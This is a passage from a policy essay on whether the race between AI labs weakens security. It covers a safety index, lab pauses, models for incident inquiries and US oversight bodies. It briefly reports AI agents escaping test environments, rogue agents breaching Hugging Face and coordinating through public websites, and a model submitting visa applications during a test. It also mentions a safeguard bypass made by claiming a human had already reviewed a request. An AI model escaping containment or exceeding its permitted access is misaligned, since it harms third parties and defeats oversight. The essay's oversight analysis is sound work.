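| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

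OpenAI has two possible grades because the index gives a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

None of the six areas is digital security. The institute says it can't assess what companies invest in protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it, so it looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. A company that gets a C+ could therefore have strong or weak security. The institute also had to assume that official statements were true, and it can't easily tell a company with poor practices from one that has good practices but discloses little about them. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which measures agreement with a policy more than conduct.

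The three companies with the highest scores are also closest to the front of the race, while several companies further back scored very badly. This pattern doesn't fit the simplest version of the critics' argument. Companies that are behind may cut more corners, or the leaders may have more money and publish more. The index doesn't provide enough evidence to tell these explanations apart. Its scores also don't reflect the July incidents, because its evidence predates them.

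A safety framework is a company's published policy on what it will do as its models become more dangerous. It can also set the level of security a model needs. Google DeepMind's, for example, refers to RAND's security levels. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger line. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements according to what competitors do, and Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on its competitors.

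These clauses are the strongest documentary evidence in the index that competition affects the labs' decisions, because the companies wrote them into their own rules. The labs may also be admitting that they were never going to stop while their rivals continued. Either way, an employee who asks for a pause can no longer point to a firm promise.

The experts also criticised who makes the final decision. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear whether any internal body could stop a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has no defined decision-maker and no oversight body. The index doesn't report a case of managers overruling security decisions to meet a release date, and the emails from OpenAI employees remain the best evidence that this has happened. But in companies organised like this, executives who wanted to put the date first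 would meet little formal resistance.

OpenAI also told the institute that its staff had used the model widely before outside testing finished. This may not have broken any rule, but it means the company can get much of the benefit of a new model before the checks are complete.

### Pauses and delays

Against all this, the two leading labs have repeatedly stopped or delayed work. The circumstances matter as much as the length of each stop.

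| When (2026) | What the lab did | What had happened before |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic moved staff to security, stopped most new features and froze changes to training environments for about a month | Two accidental leaks in March, and checks that could no longer keep up |
| July and August | Anthropic paused hacking tests, and the riskier parts of training for several weeks | Its own incidents and the Hugging Face breach |
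| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face breach |
| September | OpenAI paused training again | Another escape from a test environment |
| November | Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model until January | No particular incident, according to Amodei |

The summer pauses are weak evidence that labs put security ahead of their release schedules. By then the breaches were public, and the companies had to answer to customers, regulators and journalists. Fortune reports that Anthropic was the second lab to reveal a pause, after OpenAI, and the two pauses came close together. Neither company lost much ground to its nearest rival. OpenAI still made a major release, GPT-6 Astra, in September, only weeks after its first pause.

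The April effort is harder to classify. Anthropic says its security team acted proactively, and the three reasons it gives are about growth, not an incident. But in March, a misconfigured system had revealed information about Mythos prematurely, and later that month the company mistakenly published the source code of Claude Code. Both leaks were embarrassing, though much less serious than the failures that came later. The leaks and the arrival of Mythos probably both contributed to the effort. Still, the company gave up more than it needed to for public relations, since customers could see the missing features but not the better access controls.

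The delay in November is the best evidence against the critics. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argued that AI companies need to slow down enough to develop the technology safely, and announced several steps that Anthropic would take alone. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage on the delay. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time, so it put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. It did this mainly to improve alignment and the protection of its model weights. Amodei says that no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay.

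He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. No rival announced a matching delay, so Anthropic appears to have accepted a real disadvantage alone, which thezvi had concluded from the October filing it would not do. However, the filing had already disclosed that the company delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*.

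The same announcement also supports the critics' claim that exposure grows faster than security. By Amodei's account, Anthropic was about to begin training a model that its existing security was not good enough to protect, seven months after the company had started an emergency effort to catch up. However, the delay counts against the claim that managers always put the schedule first.

Sceptics can also point out that the six-week delay affects one stage of one model, and that Anthropic's other research continues. Thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and so encourages others to race too. METR, which Anthropic invited to examine its internal data, estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company may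 lose less by waiting at one stage, because its researchers can use the time to improve the eventual training run.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had completed the largest initial share sale on record on 19 November, raising $81 billion. Its shares rose by 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A single day's price can have many causes, but the rise is some evidence against the idea that shareholders punish any lab that slows down. Anthropic's shareholders also have little power to object, because its founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

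Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, because it was unsure of the model's safety and didn't want to start a race. He thought the decision had real commercial consequences. In 2026, he described postponing the training of a new model by six weeks as a major concession. Delaying a release differs from delaying training, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that a lab loses more from each week of caution when the race is close.

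Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. That decision will be a better test than the original announcement of whether the company gives up security to keep pace, because by then it will know how far its rivals have moved. Outsiders will be able to see whether training starts on time, but they will still depend on Anthropic to say whether the security work was finished.

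## What would an evaluation of systemic failures examine?

A systemic-failure evaluation is an official inquiry that traces one or more incidents back to systemic causes and then recommends changes. It would let a government check a lab's security without relying on the lab's word. Governments have run similar inquiries into stolen emails and plane crashes, and an inquiry into an AI lab could follow the same steps:

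1. Fix the facts. Investigators secure the records before anyone can change them, then work out what happened, when, and who knew.
2. Find the direct cause, such as an open internet connection in a test environment.
3. Find the conditions that allowed it, such as a rule that made nobody responsible for checking connections.
4. Test whether those conditions recur in other incidents or at other companies, which helps to tell a systemic failure from one person's mistake.
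5. Recommend changes, and return later to see whether anyone made them.

### Microsoft and the stolen key

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is a good example of the method in digital security. The Board was a panel of US government and private-sector experts formed in 2022 to study major cyber incidents. It spent about seven months on this one and interviewed 20 organisations.

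In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. They got in by forging the digital passes that show a user has logged in, using a Microsoft signing key, a secret code that marks the passes as genuine. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its software let the key open business and government accounts too.

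The Board never learned how the hackers got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations, from a dishonest employee to a secret quantum computer, but didn't have the logs to tell which was right. The Board could still work out why the stolen key was valid. Microsoft's business system replaced old keys automatically, but its consumer system relied on staff to do it by hand. After a large outage in 2021 linked to this manual process, Microsoft stopped replacing the consumer keys. It had no alert for old keys, so the stolen key, which it had planned to retire in March 2021, still worked two years later.

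The Board asked Microsoft's competitors how they protected their own keys, to find out whether Microsoft's practices were normal. Google had rebuilt its system after a 2009 attack by a group with links to the same hackers. Where possible, the new system replaced keys automatically and kept a record of each pass it issued, so that Google could recognise a forgery. At least one major cloud company already used each of the technical protections that the Board recommended for login systems, so Microsoft could not easily argue that they were impractical. The Board also pointed to a separate intrusion by Russian hackers, which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024.

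The Board concluded that Microsoft's corporate culture "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". The comparison with competitors is good evidence for this, but some of the other evidence is weaker. For example, one of the Board's seven reasons for calling the culture inadequate was that so many people depend on Microsoft's products. That is a reason to expect better security, but it doesn't show how good the security was.

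The case offers little evidence that competition was to blame. Google and Amazon compete with Microsoft in cloud computing, and they had protections that Microsoft lacked. After an outage, Microsoft also stopped replacing keys, so its managers may have been worried about reliability rather than a release date. But the Board advised Microsoft to consider postponing new features until its security had improved, so that the two would not compete for resources.

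The Board had no power to compel anyone to cooperate. It praised Microsoft for cooperating fully, yet it struggled to get one error corrected. In September 2023, Microsoft published a probable explanation of the theft, but soon realised it had no evidence that the key had leaked that way. It admitted this to the Board in November but did not correct its public statement until March 2024, after repeated questions. When the Board asked about its plans for a correction, Microsoft replied that describing them would reveal confidential legal advice.

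*What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded to the findings by telling all staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. In *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024), a former board member describes significant efforts by Microsoft to improve its basic security. Greene and the former member both worked on the Microsoft review, so they may be inclined to view its effects favorably, and Nadella's memo doesn't show how managers behaved when a deadline approached.

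### What became of the Board

The Board did not get the chance to check that. In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed the members of every advisory committee at the Department of Homeland Security, including the Board. The department cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The Board never finished its investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked hacking campaign that had reached at least nine telecommunications companies.

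In May 2025, four senators asked the department to re-establish the Board, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025). By mid-September, the administration had appointed no new members. It had kept the executive order that created the Board, however, and Greene, who led the team that drafted the order, took this as a sign that the Board might return.

An evaluation of an AI lab could end the same way if a government that lost interest were able to dismiss the investigators. The Microsoft review took months, but carrying out its recommendations would take years.

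### Boeing and the pressure to beat Airbus

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure examined competition more directly in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the report on its 18-month inquiry into two crashes that killed 346 people. Committee staff collected about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They also held two dozen formal interviews and heard from whistleblowers.

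Boeing had given the plane new software, called MCAS, that could automatically push its nose down based on readings from a single sensor. In both crashes, that sensor gave false readings, and the software repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. Most of the plane's pilots had not known the software existed.

The staff then examined the conditions that led to the design. Boeing was under heavy financial pressure to match a new Airbus model, the A320neo. One of its goals was to let pilots of the previous 737 fly the new one without simulator training. In 2013, Boeing planned to present MCAS as part of an existing function, partly to avoid any effect on pilot training. The staff concluded that fear of a simulator requirement affected the whole programme, and that Boeing avoided some changes that might have made the plane safer.

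This argument connects a rival's product to a commercial goal, that goal to a design decision, and the decision to a crash, which makes it much stronger than pointing out that a company was in a hurry. No public evidence about any AI lab is this complete. In their emails, OpenAI employees connect a release date to a refusal but don't mention a competitor.

Some of the other evidence about Boeing is less convincing. Managers had put countdown clocks in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule, but a company with no competitor might do that too. In a 2016 survey of more than 520 Boeing employees who checked the company's work on the FAA's behalf, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure. The figure is worrying, but the survey has no comparison group from Airbus or from a quieter period at Boeing.

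In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior Boeing factory manager, warned that exhausted workers and pressure to produce planes were putting safety at risk. Boeing did not slow production, but the staff found no evidence that the problems he reported contributed to either crash. An investigator at an AI lab would need to be equally careful about blaming haste for a breach, since a rushed lab could be breached for another reason.

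Democratic staff wrote the report without their Republican colleagues, but many of the documents they relied on are public, so readers can check their reasoning. They investigated Boeing and its regulator but not Airbus, Boeing's competitor. Their inquiry is therefore evidence of how competition affected one company's decisions, but not of whether competition usually makes planes less safe.

Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the plane had met the rules. The staff replied that if a plane could comply with the rules and crash twice in five months, the rules were at fault. An inquiry into an AI lab could likewise miss that the lab's safety framework was too weak if it only checked whether the lab had followed it.

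Three months later, Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to change how it certifies large aircraft and how much of that work it leaves to manufacturers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. In March 2023, more than two years after the law passed, the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency had met more than 60% of the law's requirements, according to AVweb's *Senate Committee Interviews Nolen On FAA Safety, Certification Reform*. Senators complained that some of the remaining work was taking too long. According to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, the agency now delegates fewer responsibilities to manufacturers and demands more openness from them.

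### Investigators who do not punish

A congressional committee wants to hold people to account in public. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, instead investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents to determine their probable cause and recommend changes. It can demand evidence, but it doesn't prosecute anyone, fine companies for unsafe practices or write safety rules. US law also keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

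The reasoning is that an engineer who admits to skipping a check helps prevent the next accident, but also gives evidence to anyone who wants to punish him. He is more likely to admit it to someone who can't punish him. The disadvantage is that a manager who knowingly took a terrible risk may face no consequences unless a regulator or court builds its own case.

Companies may be afraid to talk to investigators even when the investigators can't punish them. The Cyber Safety Review Board, loosely modelled on the NTSB, could not fine anyone. Yet when it took up the Salt Typhoon case, some victims worried that the government's cybersecurity agency, which was helping them respond, would pass what they told it to the Board. Greene, who worked at the agency at the time, was astonished that companies felt safer talking to criminal investigators and intelligence agencies. Perhaps the companies feared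 a published report more than a fine.

Greene now thinks the Board should have limited power to compel cooperation, subject to approval by officials outside it. He also thinks it should wait until an incident is over before starting a review, because a review distracts the people trying to stop the incident. It is harder to tell when an incident is over in cybersecurity than in aviation, because a company can easily believe it has shut intruders out when it hasn't, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

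Between accidents, NTSB staff study trends, train others and track whether anyone has acted on their recommendations. An AI investigator could do the same between cases.

### Which records investigators would need from a lab

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors see how a lab trains its models and allocates its computing power, read the records of its decisions, and interview staff. They also want serious incidents to trigger a new review. Investigators of systemic failures would need much of the same access, though they would be trying to find out why a lab's stated controls failed, while auditors check whether those controls exist and work.

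| Records | What investigators could learn | What could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts, on-call notes and lists of who could stop a test | Who saw a warning, and whether they had authority to act on it | Most alerts may have been false alarms |
| Risk acceptances, with the reason and the person who approved them | Whether a manager gave a release date or a rival as the reason | Staff may leave out the real reason |
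| Overdue security fixes | Which weaknesses wait longest, and whether the list is growing | A lab that searches harder finds more weaknesses |
| Security staff and computing power, compared with systems and agents | Whether protection is keeping up with growth | Automation may let each employee protect more |
| Contracts and messages with outside testers | Who had to check that a test environment was sealed | Neither company may have done what the contract required |
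| Planned and actual release dates | Whether security decisions changed near a deadline | A lab may have moved the date because of a security problem |

Notes on who could stop a run are particularly important. If on-call staff let a suspicious test continue because they thought it was harmless, the lab needs better training or alerts. If they wanted to stop it but needed permission from the manager responsible for the release, the lab needs to change who decides. The public account of OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let a test run doesn't show which explanation is closer to the truth.

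Decisions to accept a security risk should also expire. The UK's AI Security Institute let its agents use the internet based on a judgement it had made about weaker models. An investigator could ask each lab for every such decision it had not reviewed since its last two models came out. A long list would suggest that security was falling behind, even if nobody had overruled the security team.

The size of a lab's security team means little without a measure of its workload. Suppose the team grows from 100 people to 150 while the number of AI agents with accounts on the lab's network grows from 10,000 to 40,000. Each member then has to cover about 267 agents instead of 100. That may be fine if good software does most of the monitoring, so investigators should also ask how much computing power the software gets and whether the lab has turned down requests for more.

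Investigators would also need evidence from outside the lab. Hugging Face analysed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions after it was hacked, according to *AI Governance Is Repeating Cybersecurity's Mistakes* (Ivezic, 2026). Investigators could check the lab's account against a victim's records or evidence from an outside testing firm. But Ivezic, a security consultant, warns that a tester whom the lab chooses and pays will eventually reflect the lab's interests. Investigators should treat such a firm as a witness with its own reputation to protect.

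### An invented backlog

Suppose a lab adds 300 test environments a month, but its reviewers can check only 240. It uses the other 60 anyway, so after six months, 360 of the 1,800 environments it has added are running without review. Then an agent gets out of one of the unreviewed environments through an open internet connection and breaks into another company's computers.

The direct cause is the open connection, which the lab can close in minutes. But if about one environment in 120 has the same fault, three of the 360 are probably open, and the lab will go on adding more. The breach was possible because the lab produces environments faster than it checks them.

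The lab could have cleared the backlog first in 360 ÷ 240 = 1.5 months if it had added no new environments in the meantime. That is about as long as the six-week training delay that Amodei called very substantial, so a manager who feared losing a race might well have refused to wait.

However, the lab had other choices. With 25% more reviewing capacity from the start, it would never have had a backlog. With 50% more from the sixth month, it could have cleared the backlog in another six months without slowing down. It could also have checked the most dangerous environments first. If 80 of the 360 contained hacking exercises, reviewers could have finished those in ten days. An investigator should ask whether anyone proposed these less disruptive remedies and, if so, what happened.

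The answers would help to show whether the race was to blame. If nobody had counted the unreviewed environments, poor management would be the obvious explanation. If the lab had tried to hire reviewers but couldn't find them quickly enough, it had outgrown its staff. The critics would have a strong case if the head of the review team had asked for ten days and a manager had refused because a competitor was about to release a model.

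The recommendation should be specific enough for investigators to check, unlike "improve the security culture." For example, it could limit the lab to 60 unreviewed environments at any time, which is about a week's work, and ban hacking exercises in all of them. Investigators could return after six months to check whether the lab had complied with both rules.

### Testing for a link with releases

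Investigators could test the race claim better with all of a lab's security decisions over a year or two than with any single refusal. They would compare the risk acceptances and skipped reviews in the weeks before a release with those in other weeks. If the race leads managers to give up security, they should accept more risk as a release approaches.

Investigators should compare the share of security weaknesses a lab leaves unfixed before a release with the share it leaves unfixed at other times. The total can rise before a release even if the lab's standards haven't changed, because a new product brings more weaknesses to light. Suppose a lab considers 20 weaknesses a week before a release and 10 a week at other times, and leaves a fifth unfixed in both periods. It will record four risk acceptances a week before the release and two a week otherwise. Investigators would also need to allow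 for how serious each weakness was.

Even a real rise in accepted risk before releases would show that deadlines affect security, but not that competition does. The weeks after a competitor's release are more informative, because the lab being evaluated didn't choose the date. If its managers start to accept more risk after a rival takes the lead, and their own release was not already close, competition is a likely cause.

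Investigators could separate security decisions about model weights, which the race gives a lab a reason to guard, from those about test environments. If competition is weakening security, decisions about test environments should become laxer after a rival's release than decisions about weights.

Several things could still mislead them:

- A lab may postpone a release until its reviews are finished, which would make the weeks before releases look unusually careful. Investigators should use the date that the lab first planned as well as the actual one.
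- Labs hear rumours about each other, so the pressure may begin before a rival's release.
- A lab that feels it is racing all year has no quiet weeks to compare. It could give up security constantly and pass the test.
- Investigators who try many definitions of "the weeks before a release" will eventually find one that gives a striking result. They should choose the definition before they see the records.

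The small number of releases at a single lab is also a problem. If a lab made four releases in a year and accepted more risk before each one, chance alone would produce that pattern about one time in 16, assuming a rise and a fall were equally likely. With 20 releases across five labs, a rise before at least 15 of them would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. The test would be much more reliable if an investigator could see the records of several labs, which no lab can do by itself.

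### How an evaluation could go wrong

Investigators know the outcome, which makes early warnings look clearer than they were. To reduce this hindsight bias, they could show experienced security staff the alert as it appeared at the time, mixed with others that turned out to be harmless, and ask which tests the staff would have stopped. If most would have let the test that led to the failure continue, the people on duty probably made a reasonable decision with poor information.

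But a history of false alarms doesn't always justify ignoring a warning. The US State Department discovered the theft of its emails through an automatic alert that had been wrong before. Its staff still investigated, and contacted Microsoft the same day. If a lab got 200 doubtful alerts a year and paused the test for half an hour each time, it would lose only 100 hours of testing, so it could reasonably pause even if nearly all the alerts were false.

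An evaluation could also go wrong by studying only the failures. If investigators find a large backlog of overdue fixes at a lab that was breached, they may blame the backlog, even though other labs may have equally large backlogs and no breach. The Cyber Safety Review Board partly avoided this mistake by asking Microsoft's competitors about their practices. An AI inquiry should do the same. It should also count incidents that share a cause as a single case, such as those that stemmed from one fault at the testing firm Irregular.

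Labs may also alter their records after an incident. Aviation rules require an airline to seal a plane's maintenance records immediately after a crash. A whistleblower alleged that Ethiopian Airlines staff opened the records the day after the second 737 MAX crash, though nobody has established whether they changed anything. After the first crash, investigators rejected photographs that a mechanic had offered as proof of a repair, because the photographs showed a different plane. Ivezic recommends that an independent party keep the evidence in AI cases. That party would have to start as soon as a lab reports an incident, before the lab finishes its own investigation.

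Companies may start tidying their records long before an incident. Once employees expect a government to read their risk acceptances, they may write "acceptable risk" where they would have written "we can't miss the launch". Lawyers may also join sensitive discussions so that the company can call those discussions confidential. Investigators can compensate by using records made for other purposes, such as software changes, access logs and calendars. A risk acceptance dated 1 June is suspicious if the lab's computers show that someone created the file on 20 July. Protecting whistleblowers would also help, since a whistleblower gave the House committee the Boeing survey.

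Published findings should not describe an unfixed weakness or reveal that a lab's monitoring team doesn't work at weekends, because that could help attackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. But a lab would be tempted to remove whatever is embarrassing, so the investigators should decide what to remove after hearing the lab's objections. Most of what the public needs to know would be safe to publish once the lab has fixed the fault, including how long the weakness was open, who knew about it and why they left it.

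## Who could evaluate the labs, and with what powers?

By early December 2026, no government appeared to have published an inquiry of this kind into an AI lab. Officials had tested many models, but those tests show what a model can do, such as whether it can find an unknown flaw in software. Investigators evaluating the lab itself would find out who can stop a test, how long an alert waits before anyone reads it, and why managers turned down a request for better monitoring.

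Model tests would have missed the faults behind most of the 2026 incidents. Testing Anthropic's models that spring could have shown that they were good at hacking, but not that an outside firm's test environment had an open internet connection. The tests still matter for security, since a lab has to know how dangerous a model is before it can decide how tightly to confine it.

### The federal testing centre

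The main American tester is a small unit of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

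By May 2026, the centre had completed more than 40 model assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had just agreed to give it unreleased models, and Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated older agreements. Labs sometimes supply versions with weakened safeguards so that the testers can look for dangers to national security. Anthropic has fixed weaknesses that the centre found, including one that let users get past the company's safeguards by claiming that a person had already reviewed a request.

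All of this depends on the labs' consent. The centre can't demand a model, let alone a lab's incident log, and it has no permanent legal standing.

The US centre for AI safety also lacks money and stable leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Anthropic spent $10 million on computing and infrastructure about every five hours in the first half of 2026. In April, the centre's new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, where he used to work. His successor resigned within months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since then. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports, and in August Congress began asking why.

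In October, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Supporters think the move could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, while critics worry that the White House might alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Either could happen, but outsiders are unlikely to notice altered findings while the reports stay unpublished.

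### The June order and the export controls

The president's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second set of model tests. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defends government networks, uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

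The order sets confidentiality and insider-risk conditions on how the government handles a borrowed model, but it sets none on the lab's own security. It also may not be read as creating a compulsory licence for new models. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, calls the order voluntary in form but thinks it creates significant institutional machinery.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department acted without asking for consent and placed export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and on Fable 5, a public model derived from it. The controls restricted all access to both models until the department lifted them on 30 June. AEI, a Washington think tank, calls the new approach "an ad hoc licensing regime". The federal government can therefore block access to a model. However, export controls are a blunt response to bad management at a lab, because they govern who may receive a technology,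 and officials could block a model's sale without learning why nobody had checked a test environment.

The June order also tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That probably wouldn't apply to a lab whose agents escaped by accident, because the main federal hacking law generally requires intent.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the federal instrument that comes closest to examining a lab as an organisation. Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the accord's wording on hacking to the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

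Each company promises four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, and ensures they do not enter technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that those controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the board receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

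Companies listed on American stock exchanges guard against false accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. But the law requires the outside audit and the committee, and in 2002 Congress created a public body to inspect the auditors. The accord has nothing similar. Business Standard points out that it creates no government-appointed auditor, no single testing method and no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies had to police themselves.

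The accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December the administration and the six companies agreed on some. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) and Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) both list them.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
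| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline, so a company could hire one on New Year's Eve and get the first report years later. The companies also set their own minimum standards.

A competent auditor might well have caught the fault at Irregular, since auditors under the accord check whether controls work as intended, and the seal on that environment failed. An audit would be less likely to catch a spy copying model weights, because the four layers mostly cover what models do, not who can steal them. Auditors also don't have to examine controls that a lab decided not to have, so an audit that checked only the existing monitoring could miss the emails in which OpenAI employees asked for better monitoring. The accord also leaves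 each company free to choose its own speed, which is why it fails to slow the race in Gan's model.

### Official inquiries into the July incidents

On 30 July, a coalition of AI policy groups asked the White House for something close to a systemic-failure evaluation. According to MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident*, the coalition wanted the administration to work with independent auditors to investigate how the Hugging Face breach happened and whether existing safeguards and reporting arrangements were adequate. It also wanted the findings to lead to a rules-based process for assessing the risks of advanced AI.

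Two months later, on the day of the accord, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee the AI sector (Daily Sabah, *Trump weighs 10-member committee to oversee US AI sector*). The idea seems to have become the Super Intelligence Force, a task force he announced on 4 October. Its four leaders report to the president and his chief of staff (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is in charge, alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and officials from the Pentagon and the government's personnel office.

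The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the Force's first case, an Anthropic model that submitted visa applications during a test. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability". The meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

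The Force could examine how labs manage themselves, but its position makes it a doubtful judge of whether the race causes security failures. Trump gave it the task of ensuring that America keeps its lead, and he has rejected calls for a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". An official who concluded that labs were moving too fast would contradict the president, to whom the Force reports.

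One of its leaders, the FTC, already has a stronger tool. It can order companies to answer written questions under oath without bringing a case against them, and it could use those orders to ask several labs the same questions about risk acceptances and release dates. It can also sue a company that misleads customers about its security.

Congress has made the most direct publicly known official demand for OpenAI's records. On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions and asked the company to provide, by 1 October, its policies and records on rogue AI activity, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. He complained that the company had "redacted many important details" from its account. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote separately about reports that OpenAI's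 agents had used public websites to coordinate.

Hawley's questions cover the organisation as well as the model. But he called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests before it had answered them, so readers of any findings should check whether the evidence could have changed his mind. No findings seem to have appeared by early December. Congressional committees can compel companies to hand over documents, as the Boeing inquiry showed, but their investigations depend on the chairman's interest, which may fade before the work is finished.

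### What the states can demand

The states have gone further than the federal government in imposing binding duties. The California Legislature's *SB 53* has applied since January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025) describes it as a pared-back successor to a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 after industry opposition.

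Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by outsiders and their own staff. They must also send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. The law protects employees who report serious risks, which could help an investigator find people like the OpenAI staff who complained about monitoring.

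California sets no minimum standard of security, however, so a lab that promises little and keeps its promise complies with the law. Congressional staff found the same weakness in the rules for Boeing's aircraft. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Anthropic took in that much revenue about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

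New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a similar revenue threshold. It will require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days for reporting, but the two states use the same definition of an incident, which matters more than the difference in deadlines.

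Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

California has instead begun to regulate the auditors. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813, which Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. Under AB 1405, from January 2029 nobody in the state may sell an audit of an AI company's compliance with state law without registering first. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that could affect their judgement. They also may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible at that company for what is being audited. SB 813 adds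 a voluntary higher tier, in which the state approves "independent verification organisations".

Neither law requires a lab to hire an auditor, though an audit can help a company limit its legal liability for harm. Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered officials to speed up the work and brought some deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raises the possibility of stationing the approved organisations inside frontier companies, where they could watch a lab in the weeks before a release, which the accord's auditors cannot do.

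### The reporting gap

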